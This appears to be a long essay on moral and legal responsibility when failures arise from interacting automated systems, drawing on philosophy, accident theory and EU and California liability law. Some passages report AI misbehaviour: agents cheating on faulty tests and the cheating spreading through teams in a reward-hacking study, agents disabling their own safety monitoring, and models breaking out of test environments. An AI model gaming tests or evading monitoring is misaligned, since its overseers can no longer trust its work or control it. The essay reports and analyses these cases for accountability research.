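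Floridi discusses two Dutch Supreme Court cases. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the court held three cyclists riding abreast all fully responsible, including the two who had been riding legally until the third arrived, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have been much harder to move.

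Under this scheme, the document vendor, the fraud team and the credit team would each be fully responsible for the courier's refusal. The collections vendor would be too, unless it could show that its late calls hadn't raised the credit model's estimates. All ten lenders would also be fully responsible for the failed businesses, since the scheme requires a network of causes but doesn't require a common organisation.

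An obvious objection is that this is unfair to people who did nothing wrong. Floridi accepts part of it. He says that some responsibility is tragic, and that people can be responsible for what they couldn't have prevented. In other cases, a public announcement offsets some of the unfairness by giving people a chance to act. He adds that the aim is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. That softens the objection, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier description of the responsible parties as open to blame and praise.

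The announcement works for cyclists because they can see the third cyclist coming. The vendor's engineer can't see the credit cutoff, so warning her that she will be responsible for refusals doesn't tell her what to change. The ruling on the boats is a better guide because it depends on who could have corrected the situation at reasonable cost. Floridi similarly suggests adjusting responsibility to each party's ability to avoid the outcome. But the more he adjusts it, the closer his view comes to the ordinary requirement of control, and the less it helps with cases where nobody had control.

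Floridi also worries that people will become too cautious. A nervous cyclist may refuse to ride in a pair, and parties may leave a network to avoid being held responsible for it. With the ten lenders this would be perverse, because a lender could avoid responsibility for the town by never lending there, which is the harm the scheme was meant to prevent. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, and compares them to insurance.

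### Group agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge them, and has enough control to act on its judgement.

A voting procedure can commit a company to something that every member opposes, so a company's decisions are not always just those of its members. Suppose three of the lender's managers agree to use the "unverified" mark in the fraud model only if it is accurate, lawful and fair, and to settle each point by majority vote.

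| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Fair? | Use the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company, by majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each manager can truthfully say that they were against it. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks put it, the agency here is irreducibly collective.

The philosopher David Copp uses such excuses to argue for group responsibility. In one summary of his argument, he imagines a wrong for which every member of an organisation has an excuse or justification. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, so he concludes that the organisation must be. This argument depends on the claim that somebody must be to blame, but sometimes what happened was just an accident. Pettit adds a practical reason to hold organisations responsible, since people could otherwise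 use them to escape blame.

The lender seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. It has a board, procedures for making policy, and a complaints department that could have told it about blurred payslips. It never voted on whether to refuse couriers, but it could have examined how its steps fitted together and changed them. It is therefore reasonable to blame the lender even if no employee deserves much blame. The vendors are separate agents and would have to answer for their own decisions.

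This approach does not apply to the ten lenders, because they have no joint procedure, shared policy or way to consider a question together. "The market stopped lending" describes what the ten lenders did, and there is no additional group agent to blame for it. The high-frequency traders in the Flash Crash were in the same position. If the lenders formed an association with power over lending rules, it might qualify as a group agent, but it couldn't be responsible for anything that happened before it existed.

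### Young's duty to change the structure

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for a culprit was often the wrong response. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she describes Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat and struggles to find another she can afford near her work. When she finds one, the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. Everyone has treated her lawfully and mostly decently, yet she faces homelessness. Young calls this *structural injustice*, because it results from many people acting within accepted rules.

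Under her *social connection model*, people share responsibility for such an injustice if their actions contribute to the processes that produce it, even if they aren't at fault. Their responsibility is to join with others in changing those processes from now on, rather than to take blame for the past. To decide what to do, they can consider how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they can act through an existing group.

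Young's account fits the ten lenders better than the alternatives. It doesn't require a group agent to exist already, because organising is part of the duty. Large lenders should do more than small ones because they have more power. The ten might agree to phase out lending when unemployment rises, or ask a regulator to coordinate them. The town's businesses would share the responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in change. Some critics find it harsh to ask this of victims, though Young doesn't blame the victims for their situation.

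The model seems less useful for the single lender. Under it, the lender should work with others against the exclusion of people with poor phones or thin credit files, which is worthwhile. But the lender can fix its own four steps on its own, and under a model that avoids blame, it may not be held sufficiently accountable for failing to do so.

The strongest objection is that the responsibility is too vague to enforce. Young didn't say how much a lender must spend, by when, or how anyone could tell it had done enough. She accepted this, and distinguished a responsibility, which leaves people to judge how to carry it out, from a duty, which specifies the action. A lender that attended one industry meeting a year could claim to be meeting this responsibility.

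A narrower forward-looking duty is easier to check, because a regulator or a complainant could tell whether someone had met it. In the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares the makers and users of a system to the parents of a child who has broken something. The makers and users may not be to blame, but they should apologise, explain and put things right, because the system is bound up with their professional identity, a relationship Goetze calls "moral entanglement". If a lender's staff can't explain its system, they should replace it. But each of the ten lenders is entangled only with its own rule, and there may be nothing wrong with any one rule on its own.

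Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, questions whether a forward-looking duty can stay free of blame. She argues that people who have a responsibility to change something and fail to do so in time are guilty of that failure. The possibility of blame gives Young's duty some of the force it otherwise lacks. When the factory closed, the ten lenders could perhaps say that nobody could have foreseen the result, but they can't say so again if they keep the same rules and another town loses its credit in the same way.

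## When does calling a failure emergent explain it, and when does it excuse someone?

After the ten lenders stop lending in the same town, their managers might say that the shortage of credit "emerged" from their separate rules. They could mean any of three things:

- No single rule contains the shortage.
- Nobody predicted it.
- Nobody could have prevented it.

Anyone can confirm the claim about the rules by reading them. Only the claims about prediction and prevention could excuse anyone, and they need separate evidence of what people knew and could do. But a listener who agrees that the shortage was emergent may accept all three claims together.

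*Emergent behaviour* is system-level behaviour that arises from interaction and isn't visible from any part alone. Some definitions add that people can't easily predict the behaviour from the parts, including the one Daniel Trusilo uses when writing about military AI in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. Under that definition, it is circular to argue that nobody could have predicted a failure because it was emergent.

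### Emergent but predictable

The Game of Life, a mathematical game devised by John Conway and used as an example in *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997), shows how the claims differ. It runs on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell stays alive if two or three are. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has five live cells. It spreads irregularly and sends out "gliders", small groups of cells that travel across the grid. Nobody knows how to work out from the rule alone whether the pattern will grow for ever, but people who ran it found that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

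Bedau calls a state of a whole system *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, applying the rules step by step. The limited growth of the R pentomino, a five-cell starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, seems to fit, though Bedau knows of no proof that it can't be predicted without simulation. The game's rule doesn't mention gliders or an end to growth, yet anyone can predict both by running the game.

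Bedau drops the requirement, found in several older accounts, that an emergent property be unpredictable even in principle. He sees little scientific use for *strong emergence*, in which a whole has causal powers that don't come from its parts, and calls it "uncomfortably like magic".

Weak emergence is a fact about a system, regardless of what people know about it. Calling the courier's refusal emergent therefore doesn't show whether the lender had ever tested a blurred payslip. Simulating the courier's case would have taken three steps.

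Some behaviour that no single part contains can be predicted without a simulation. Ensign and colleagues proved mathematically that their urn model produces runaway patrols, so that result isn't weakly emergent by Bedau's definition.

People may be able to measure how often something happens even when single cases are hard to predict. You usually can't tell by looking at a random starting pattern whether it will soon produce a glider, but you can run many such patterns and count how many do. The lender could similarly blur the photographs in thousands of old applications and run them through its four steps. Trusilo adds that a swarm of drones can become more reliable as a whole even as its individual drones become less predictable.

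A failure that is predictable in principle may not be predictable in practice. To simulate a market, someone would need every trader's rules and every order that arrives from outside, and the ten lenders don't have one another's rules. Perhaps nobody could have predicted a particular failure, but that depends on who had the rules, the data and the time to run the simulation. *Setting the demons loose*, a later philosophy paper, argues that a system can lack computational shortcuts without being unpredictable.

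Prevention doesn't always require prediction. The Game of Life has "eaters", patterns that destroy incoming gliders, and a player can put one in place without knowing when a glider will come. The five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash didn't require a forecast either. But one of the ten lenders might foresee the shortage of credit and be unable to prevent it alone.

### "Autonomous" and "rogue"

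People sometimes explain a failure by saying that an AI system is autonomous. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers call a system autonomous if it operates without a prompt at each step, while philosophers following Kant use the word for the capacity to give oneself moral law. Medsker and Virmani argue that no current AI has that capacity, and that confusing the two meanings hides human choices. They call "autonomous behaviour" a *terminal explanation*, because it seems to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible. If an agent deletes a company's live system, people still designed its training, set its permissions and authorised its use. California no longer lets defendants in civil cases use an AI's autonomy as a defence.

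Cybernetic Forests' 2026 essay *The System From Nowhere* makes a similar complaint about headlines saying that OpenAI's models "went rogue" and attacked another company. According to the essay, this wording left out OpenAI's decisions to remove the cybersecurity restrictions and to test on a machine with a live network connection. What counts as the cause depends partly on whether an observer treats the system as the model alone or includes the people who built and tested it.

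These arguments establish causal responsibility more easily than moral responsibility. Human choices lie behind every automated failure, so finding those choices doesn't show that anyone chose badly. For example, the document vendor's engineer had to set the threshold somewhere.

An observer can also keep widening the boundary. The economist Dan Davies, in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, borrows an example from Bovens and Paul 't Hart about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One can blame the people at the rocket's manufacturer for ignoring warnings about rubber seals in the cold, or blame poor communication with NASA. One can also blame NASA for no longer cancelling launches whenever there was a concern, or the competition for budget that pushed it to keep launching. Davies thinks all of these explanations can be true at once, and that investigators tend to choose the level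 of analysis that suits whom they want to blame.

### Agency laundering

An organisation can do wrong by concealing its part in a decision, even if the decision itself was acceptable. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to mixing illegal money with legitimate income. In their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

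1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives a process, person or other entity a causal role in that area.
3. It states or implies that this process has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events that it is responsible for.

Their simplest example involves no computers. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do so, but fears the reaction. The head appoints a committee of people who want the same thing, then tells critics that the committee decided. Suppose instead that the head believes in departmental democracy and appoints an ordinary committee, knowing how it will vote. The first four conditions may still hold, but the head only has to explain why a committee should decide, and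 can do so honestly.

Uber's surge pricing is an example with a feedback loop. The app tells drivers when Uber predicts that high demand will raise fares. Drivers go to the busy area, their arrival reduces the shortage, and some end up carrying passengers at ordinary fares. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues consider this laundering, because Uber designed the pricing system and used the prediction to draw drivers in. They don't make the same objection to messages telling drivers that they are close to an earnings goal. Those messages also keep people driving, but Uber is open about their purpose.

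The invented lender would meet all five conditions if it told the courier only that its "objective risk system" had decided. It could instead explain that the document check couldn't read the photograph and that the lender had chosen to let this raise the estimated risk. The refusal might be just as unfair, but the courier would know which choice to challenge.

Public bodies can launder their agency too. Houston's school district used scores to dismiss teachers, and the scores were so interconnected that nobody could recalculate one without recalculating them all. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress, which isn't the same as measuring a teacher's contribution to it. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a software score for the risk of reoffending but required independent reasons to support the sentence.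 Rubel and colleagues think this keeps responsibility with the judge, although they accept that a judge might invent reasons to fit a score.

They also warn that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency. Suppose a toymaker sells a learning toy without testing whether it could knock over a small child. If the toy injures a child, the toymaker may say that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury. Calling a failure emergent can serve the same purpose.

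But the definition takes as given who was responsible, so it doesn't help to establish that. If the toymaker had tested the toy thoroughly, the same statement might be an honest explanation. Rubel and colleagues also leave open whether someone can launder their agency unintentionally, which matters when a manager sincerely believes that the system decided.

### Accountability sinks

A decision can lack an owner even if nobody is hiding anything. In an interview, Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies defines an *accountability sink* as a mechanism that creates a decision with no identifiable human owner. According to a passage from his book *The Unaccountability Machine* in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, the mechanism must also prevent the reactions of the people affected from changing how the system operates.

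A Working Library gives the example of a hotel company whose executive cuts the cleaning staff. A guest arrives and the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher, but neither the clerk nor the guest can reach the executive. This arrangement meets both of Davies's conditions. If the clerk's reports of late rooms went to the executive, who had to review staffing when they passed a set number, the link between guest and executive would be intact, even though the guest would still have to wait.

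The lender has an accountability sink if complaints about refusals go no further than its telephone staff. Robodebt had an unusually clear one, since the income averaging continued even after people won their cases at the tribunal.

Davies told Salon that he had planned to write about how terrible accountability sinks were, but came to think a modern economy couldn't work if individuals made every decision personally. People want a judge to follow written law rather than personal preference, for example. He thinks managers create some sinks to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions on a large scale. He calls the market "a fantastic accountability sink", because politicians can blame the bond market for their own choices, and the ten lenders could likewise blame the market for theirs.

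Davies proposes that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This fits the hotel clerk. Taken literally, though, the rule would excuse a manager who set a harmful cutoff and then resigned, so it must also cover what people could have changed at the time.

### When there may be no culprit

Looking for someone to blame can also mislead investigators. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* classifies systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts can interact in ways that designers and operators don't expect. In a *tightly coupled* system, failures spread quickly and there is little slack for stopping them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled,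 but its parts interact in simple ways.

Perrow argues that in a complex and tightly coupled system, such as a nuclear plant, small failures will occasionally combine and defeat the safeguards. He calls this a *normal accident* because the system's structure makes it inevitable, even if it is rare.

The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four by itself. In the purest kind of normal accident, no designer, manager or operator does anything seriously wrong. If investigators blame the operators anyway, the company can retrain or replace them and leave the design unchanged. Investigators may also blame two conditions they find after an accident without checking how many other plants had both and ran safely.

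Perrow doesn't explain every disaster this way. He writes that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger all involved large, avoidable mistakes, and that failures of single components are far more common than normal accidents.

Perrow's own main example, Three Mile Island, is open to doubt as well. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that in September 1977 operators at a similar plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling water too early, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Ohio plant was running at about 9% of capacity and escaped core damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer suggested warning every plant with the same equipment. His memo passed between departments for months, until a colleague asked about it at a water cooler and got an ambiguous answer. The manufacturer sent out the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident, 19 months after he wrote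 it.

Perrow replies that the memo stands out only in hindsight. Plants sent the US regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and the manufacturer's staff had other work that seemed more urgent. This is a reasonable defence of a busy employee who overlooked one memo, but a weaker one of the manufacturer, which knew that operators had made this mistake and could have written to its customers.

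Perrow also observes that owners don't want to call an accident normal, because that would admit liability and imply that it will happen again. They prefer to call it "unique", like a giant earthquake, because then nobody is liable. Failing that, they call it "discrete", meaning that one thing went wrong and they can fix it. A company that says a failure emerged from its system's structure is therefore also conceding, perhaps without realising it, that the same structure can produce another failure.

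People choose that structure. In Perrow's account, the US nuclear industry scaled up a naval reactor design to save money, while Canada's reactors were reportedly safer but less efficient. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission ruled that existing plants didn't need a backup system for emergency shutdown, because adding one would cost too much. People who make such choices can be responsible for accepting a risk even if they can't foresee the particular accident. Perrow thinks society should abandon some potentially catastrophic systems, scale them back sharply or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling.

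This reply works well for the invented lender but less well for the ten lenders, because nobody designed the combination of their rules. A regulator with power over all ten might be responsible for not examining the combination, but only if it had some reason to do so.

### Cheating among AI agents

A pattern across a whole population can also have a local cause that researchers can find by experiment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

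Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence, rather than an emergent effect of teamwork, could have caused the increase, so Vaid tested it separately.

| Agents, all with no earlier work to copy | Cheated |
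|---|---|
| Working alone, with the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 |
| In a team, without the sentence | 4 of 68 |

Most of the first cheating came from the sentence in the team's instructions, not from the agents working as a team. Anyone could have discovered this by giving the same instructions to a single agent.

The spread of cheating, however, depended on interaction. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the label included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejecting cheats from the start also helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat still cheated.

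Vaid also placed one planted cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose to 30% within three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and to 12% when they posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because agents near a cheater may have differed in other ways, such as the problem they were working on.

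Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Within those limits, the study shows that an inquiry need not stop at "it emerged". People wrote the sentence, chose a check that accepted bad code and let agents read one another's work. The person who wrote the sentence had little reason to expect it to encourage cheating, so blaming them for the first case would be harsh. An operator who knows of the study and uses the same set-up without better checks has less excuse.

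### Wording an unexplained failure

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI said that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It hadn't determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

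This wording is more useful than "the agents went rogue", because it separates what happened from why and gives two explanations that further tests might distinguish. But an investigator doesn't need to know why the agents weakened the monitoring to ask why they were able to. OpenAI said it had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, so the problem wasn't confined to one event.

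### What an investigator can ask

Investigators can learn more by asking specific questions than by arguing over whether a failure was emergent, but they will need records to answer those questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about an agent's tools as useful evidence.

1. *Was this type of failure known?* An exact precedent isn't necessary. Complaints, near misses and published experiments can all show that someone should have expected trouble, as the Ohio plant did for Three Mile Island.
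2. *Did anyone measure the joint outcome?* If not, the investigator should find out who decided what to measure.
3. *Who set the thresholds?* This includes permissions and connections between steps, such as the lender's use of the "unverified" mark in its fraud model.
4. *Who benefited?* Rubel and colleagues describe how Facebook's software generated antisemitic categories for targeting advertisements, while the company saved the cost of having people review them. A benefit doesn't prove fault, but it can show who had a reason not to look.
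5. *Who could stop it?* One person may have had the authority, or several companies may have had to agree. The investigator also needs to know whether those people could have learned of the problem in time.
6. *What changed after the first warning?* OpenAI's record in 2026 includes both good and bad answers. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company says that it paused internal access to a model after seeing failures that its tests had missed, then added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they breached another company.

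## Whom does the law hold liable when many systems contribute to a harm?

An investigator can conclude that several organisations contributed to a failure, but a court has to decide whether a particular defendant owes a particular claimant money. In this section, responsibility means legal liability. Lawmakers can assign it in several ways, and an invented accident illustrates how well each works when nobody decided the overall outcome.

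A patient uses a home-care AI agent sold by firm X. She asks it to renew her medicines. X's agent picks an agent run by firm Y from an online directory and has it merge her two prescription lists. X's agent then passes the merged list to firm Z's agent, which programs her automatic pill dispenser. Her blood thinner is on one list under its brand name and on the other under its generic name. Y's agent keeps both entries and adds the note "possible duplicate". Z's agent reads only names and doses, so it ignores the note. It checks each entry against the maximum dose, finds both acceptable and loads the dispenser. The patient takes a double dose and spends a week in hospital.

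All three agents followed their specifications, and nobody at X chose Y or Z.

### Barring an excuse

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

This barred a defence that no court seems to have accepted. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, there were no examples of anyone winning with it. The briefing describes a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

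AB 316 leaves other defences open. Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. A late amendment addressed this, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, on whether they could have foreseen the harm, and on the fault of other people. The claimant still has to prove a case. In a hypothetical from an analysis for the California Legislature, a navigation system accelerates into a pedestrian, who wins by showing flaws in the company's design or testing, regardless of what the AI "decided".

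In the patient's case, X can't defend itself by saying that its agent chose Z independently, but it can argue that it had no reason to expect an agent that ignores notes. Y can point to the note it wrote, and Z can argue that a duplicate should never have reached it. The law permits all three arguments, and together they may leave the patient unable to sue anyone successfully.

Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, made a similar objection. She argued that AB 316 is written for one AI system with an identifiable developer, and that when three companies' systems interact, it doesn't specify which company cannot use the defence. The statute seems clearer than that, since its wording covers every defendant who developed or used the AI, so none of the three can use the defence. Her wider point is sound, though, because denying the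 defence to all three doesn't determine which of them must pay.

Srinivasan also explains why older doctrines may not fill the gap. US product liability rules for components are designed for cases where an assembler chose the parts, but X's agent chose Y and Z while it was running. An employer's liability for its workers depends on someone having authorised the act, and the chain of authorisation breaks when one company's agent delegates to another's. Courts can also hold several wrongdoers liable together, but they need to know what passed between the agents to divide fault.

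She proposes compulsory records of every handoff between agents, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and a rule for allocating liability. One option she offers is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer shows otherwise. The patient could then start with X, the only one of the three firms she has heard of. X would also have a reason to restrict which agents its own agent may hire. The likely drawback is that X would deal only with a few established firms, even where a newcomer's agent was safer.

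### Sharing liability

Under *joint and several liability*, a claimant can recover her whole loss from any liable party, which can then ask the others to contribute. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share, so the claimant bears the share of any party that can't pay.

Since California voters approved Proposition 51 in 1986, defendants in ordinary negligence cases there have been jointly liable for economic losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as pain. Suppose a jury awards the patient $60,000 for economic losses and $40,000 for pain. It assigns 20% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 50% to Z, and Z is bankrupt.

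| Rule | From X and Y together | Patient's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability only | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| California's mixture | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $0 |

Joint liability moves the risk of a missing or bankrupt defendant from the victim to the other defendants. The victim also doesn't have to wait for experts to agree on each defendant's share. But joint liability applies only to parties that a court has already found liable, so it doesn't help a patient who can't show that any of the firms did anything wrong.

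Courts have occasionally relaxed that requirement. In *Summers v. Tice*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and he couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. This would help the patient if all three firms had been careless and she couldn't tell whose carelessness had harmed her. But both hunters had clearly been negligent, whereas each of the three firms will deny that it was.

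### Products without fault

The EU has gone further for bodily injury. Its Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took every care. "Product" now includes software, and a company that sells software under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if another firm wrote it.

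A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. To judge this, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including ones connected to it. This is the closest the directive comes to recognising that products can be unsafe together even when each is sound on its own. X therefore can't rely only on testing its agent in isolation. A prescription assistant that doesn't check whether other agents have dropped free-text notes may be defective if a careful developer would expect them to do so.

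The claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but she gets help with the evidence:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence at their disposal. Trade secrecy may justify confidential handling of that evidence, and the court weighs it when deciding how much disclosure is proportionate.
- If a firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
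- If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The firms can rebut all of these presumptions. The first rule also has a gap that matters when agents interact. Z can disclose only what it has, so if it never recorded what its agent received from X's, an order to disclose will produce nothing. A court might treat the missing records as a reason for the third kind of help, but the text doesn't require firms to create such records.

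If more than one firm is liable, the patient can recover full compensation from any of them, and X can't reduce what it owes her by showing that Z also contributed. X also can't exclude liability in its terms of service. It might argue that its product wasn't defective, or that science couldn't have revealed the defect. The second defence is narrow because it depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on whether X thought to test for the defect. Here, someone could have found it by running a list with a duplicated drug through the chain.

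It is harder to say whether Y and Z are liable as component makers. The maker of a defective component shares liability if the main manufacturer connected the component to the product, or authorised or consented to the connection. X can say that it never approved Y, and the patient can reply that X built its agent to find other agents and connect to them. Courts have not yet settled this, but she can also sue Y and Z as manufacturers of their own software. If all three products are as safe as people are entitled to expect, none of the firms has to pay under the directive.

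The directive also excludes purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of non-professional data, along with their financial consequences. The patient could claim lost wages because they follow from her injury, but the courier whom the invented lender refused could claim nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money that an agent loses.

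### When and where the new rules apply

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A correction in May removed a one-day gap, so the directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

Many EU countries are late in writing the Product Liability Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an October press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky's *Neue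 Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A claimant generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so a patient in a late country may have to rely on the old national law for a while.

The drafts also differ on when proof is difficult enough to trigger a presumption. Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that science couldn't have revealed the defect.

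In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for fault-based claims that could have helped with some losses outside product liability, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability legislation. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates what companies must do before and during use, and it gives an injured person no general right to compensation.

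### Assigning roles

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties according to their role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, mostly to check that the provider has met its own duties.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A provider must manage risks, test the system, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name takes on the provider's duties. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

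These duties aren't in force yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

Even then, the Act will treat linked parts of the invented lender's process differently. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, but the list expressly excludes software for detecting financial fraud. The credit model will therefore need risk management and human oversight, while the fraud model whose score feeds into it may not. A careful provider of the credit model would examine its inputs, but the extra duties would not automatically extend to the vendor of the document check, one step earlier, where the blurred payslip was processed.

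The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. A company could therefore lawfully delete the relevant log before the patient's lawyer asks for it, unless another law or duty required the company to keep it longer. Each log also covers one system, and the Act doesn't require a common case number or the tamper-evident records that would let a court follow a task from X to Z.

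To connect companies in a supply chain, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the firms that supply its tools or components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs from them. This works when a lender buys a document check, but it is hard to see how it would work when one agent finds another in a directory and hires it a second later, unless everyone in the directory has accepted standard terms in advance.

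Role-based duties can still help claimants get compensation. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect, so a provider that skipped the required testing may find it harder to defend a claim. Claimants can't use breaches of the postponed duties to support this presumption until those duties apply.

### Judging outcomes

In discrimination law, a *disparate impact* claim avoids tracing causes through every part of a system. It challenges a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, and it requires no proof that anyone intended the harm.

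Until July 2026, this was also the federal standard for US lending. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by a consumer law group, reproduces the old wording. A lender's practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately affected a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that less discriminatory means couldn't reasonably meet as well.

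In the earlier lending example, the penalty for uncertainty fell hardest on people with little credit history. A thin credit file isn't a protected characteristic, but national origin is, and recent immigrants may be more likely to have thin files. Under the old standard, an applicant could compare approval rates by national origin. The lender would then have to justify the penalty, and the applicant could propose a smaller one that predicted defaults about as well. Nobody would have to establish what each team had intended. The comparison would be the same if X, Y and Z supplied the lender's agents, because it concerns the lender's results.

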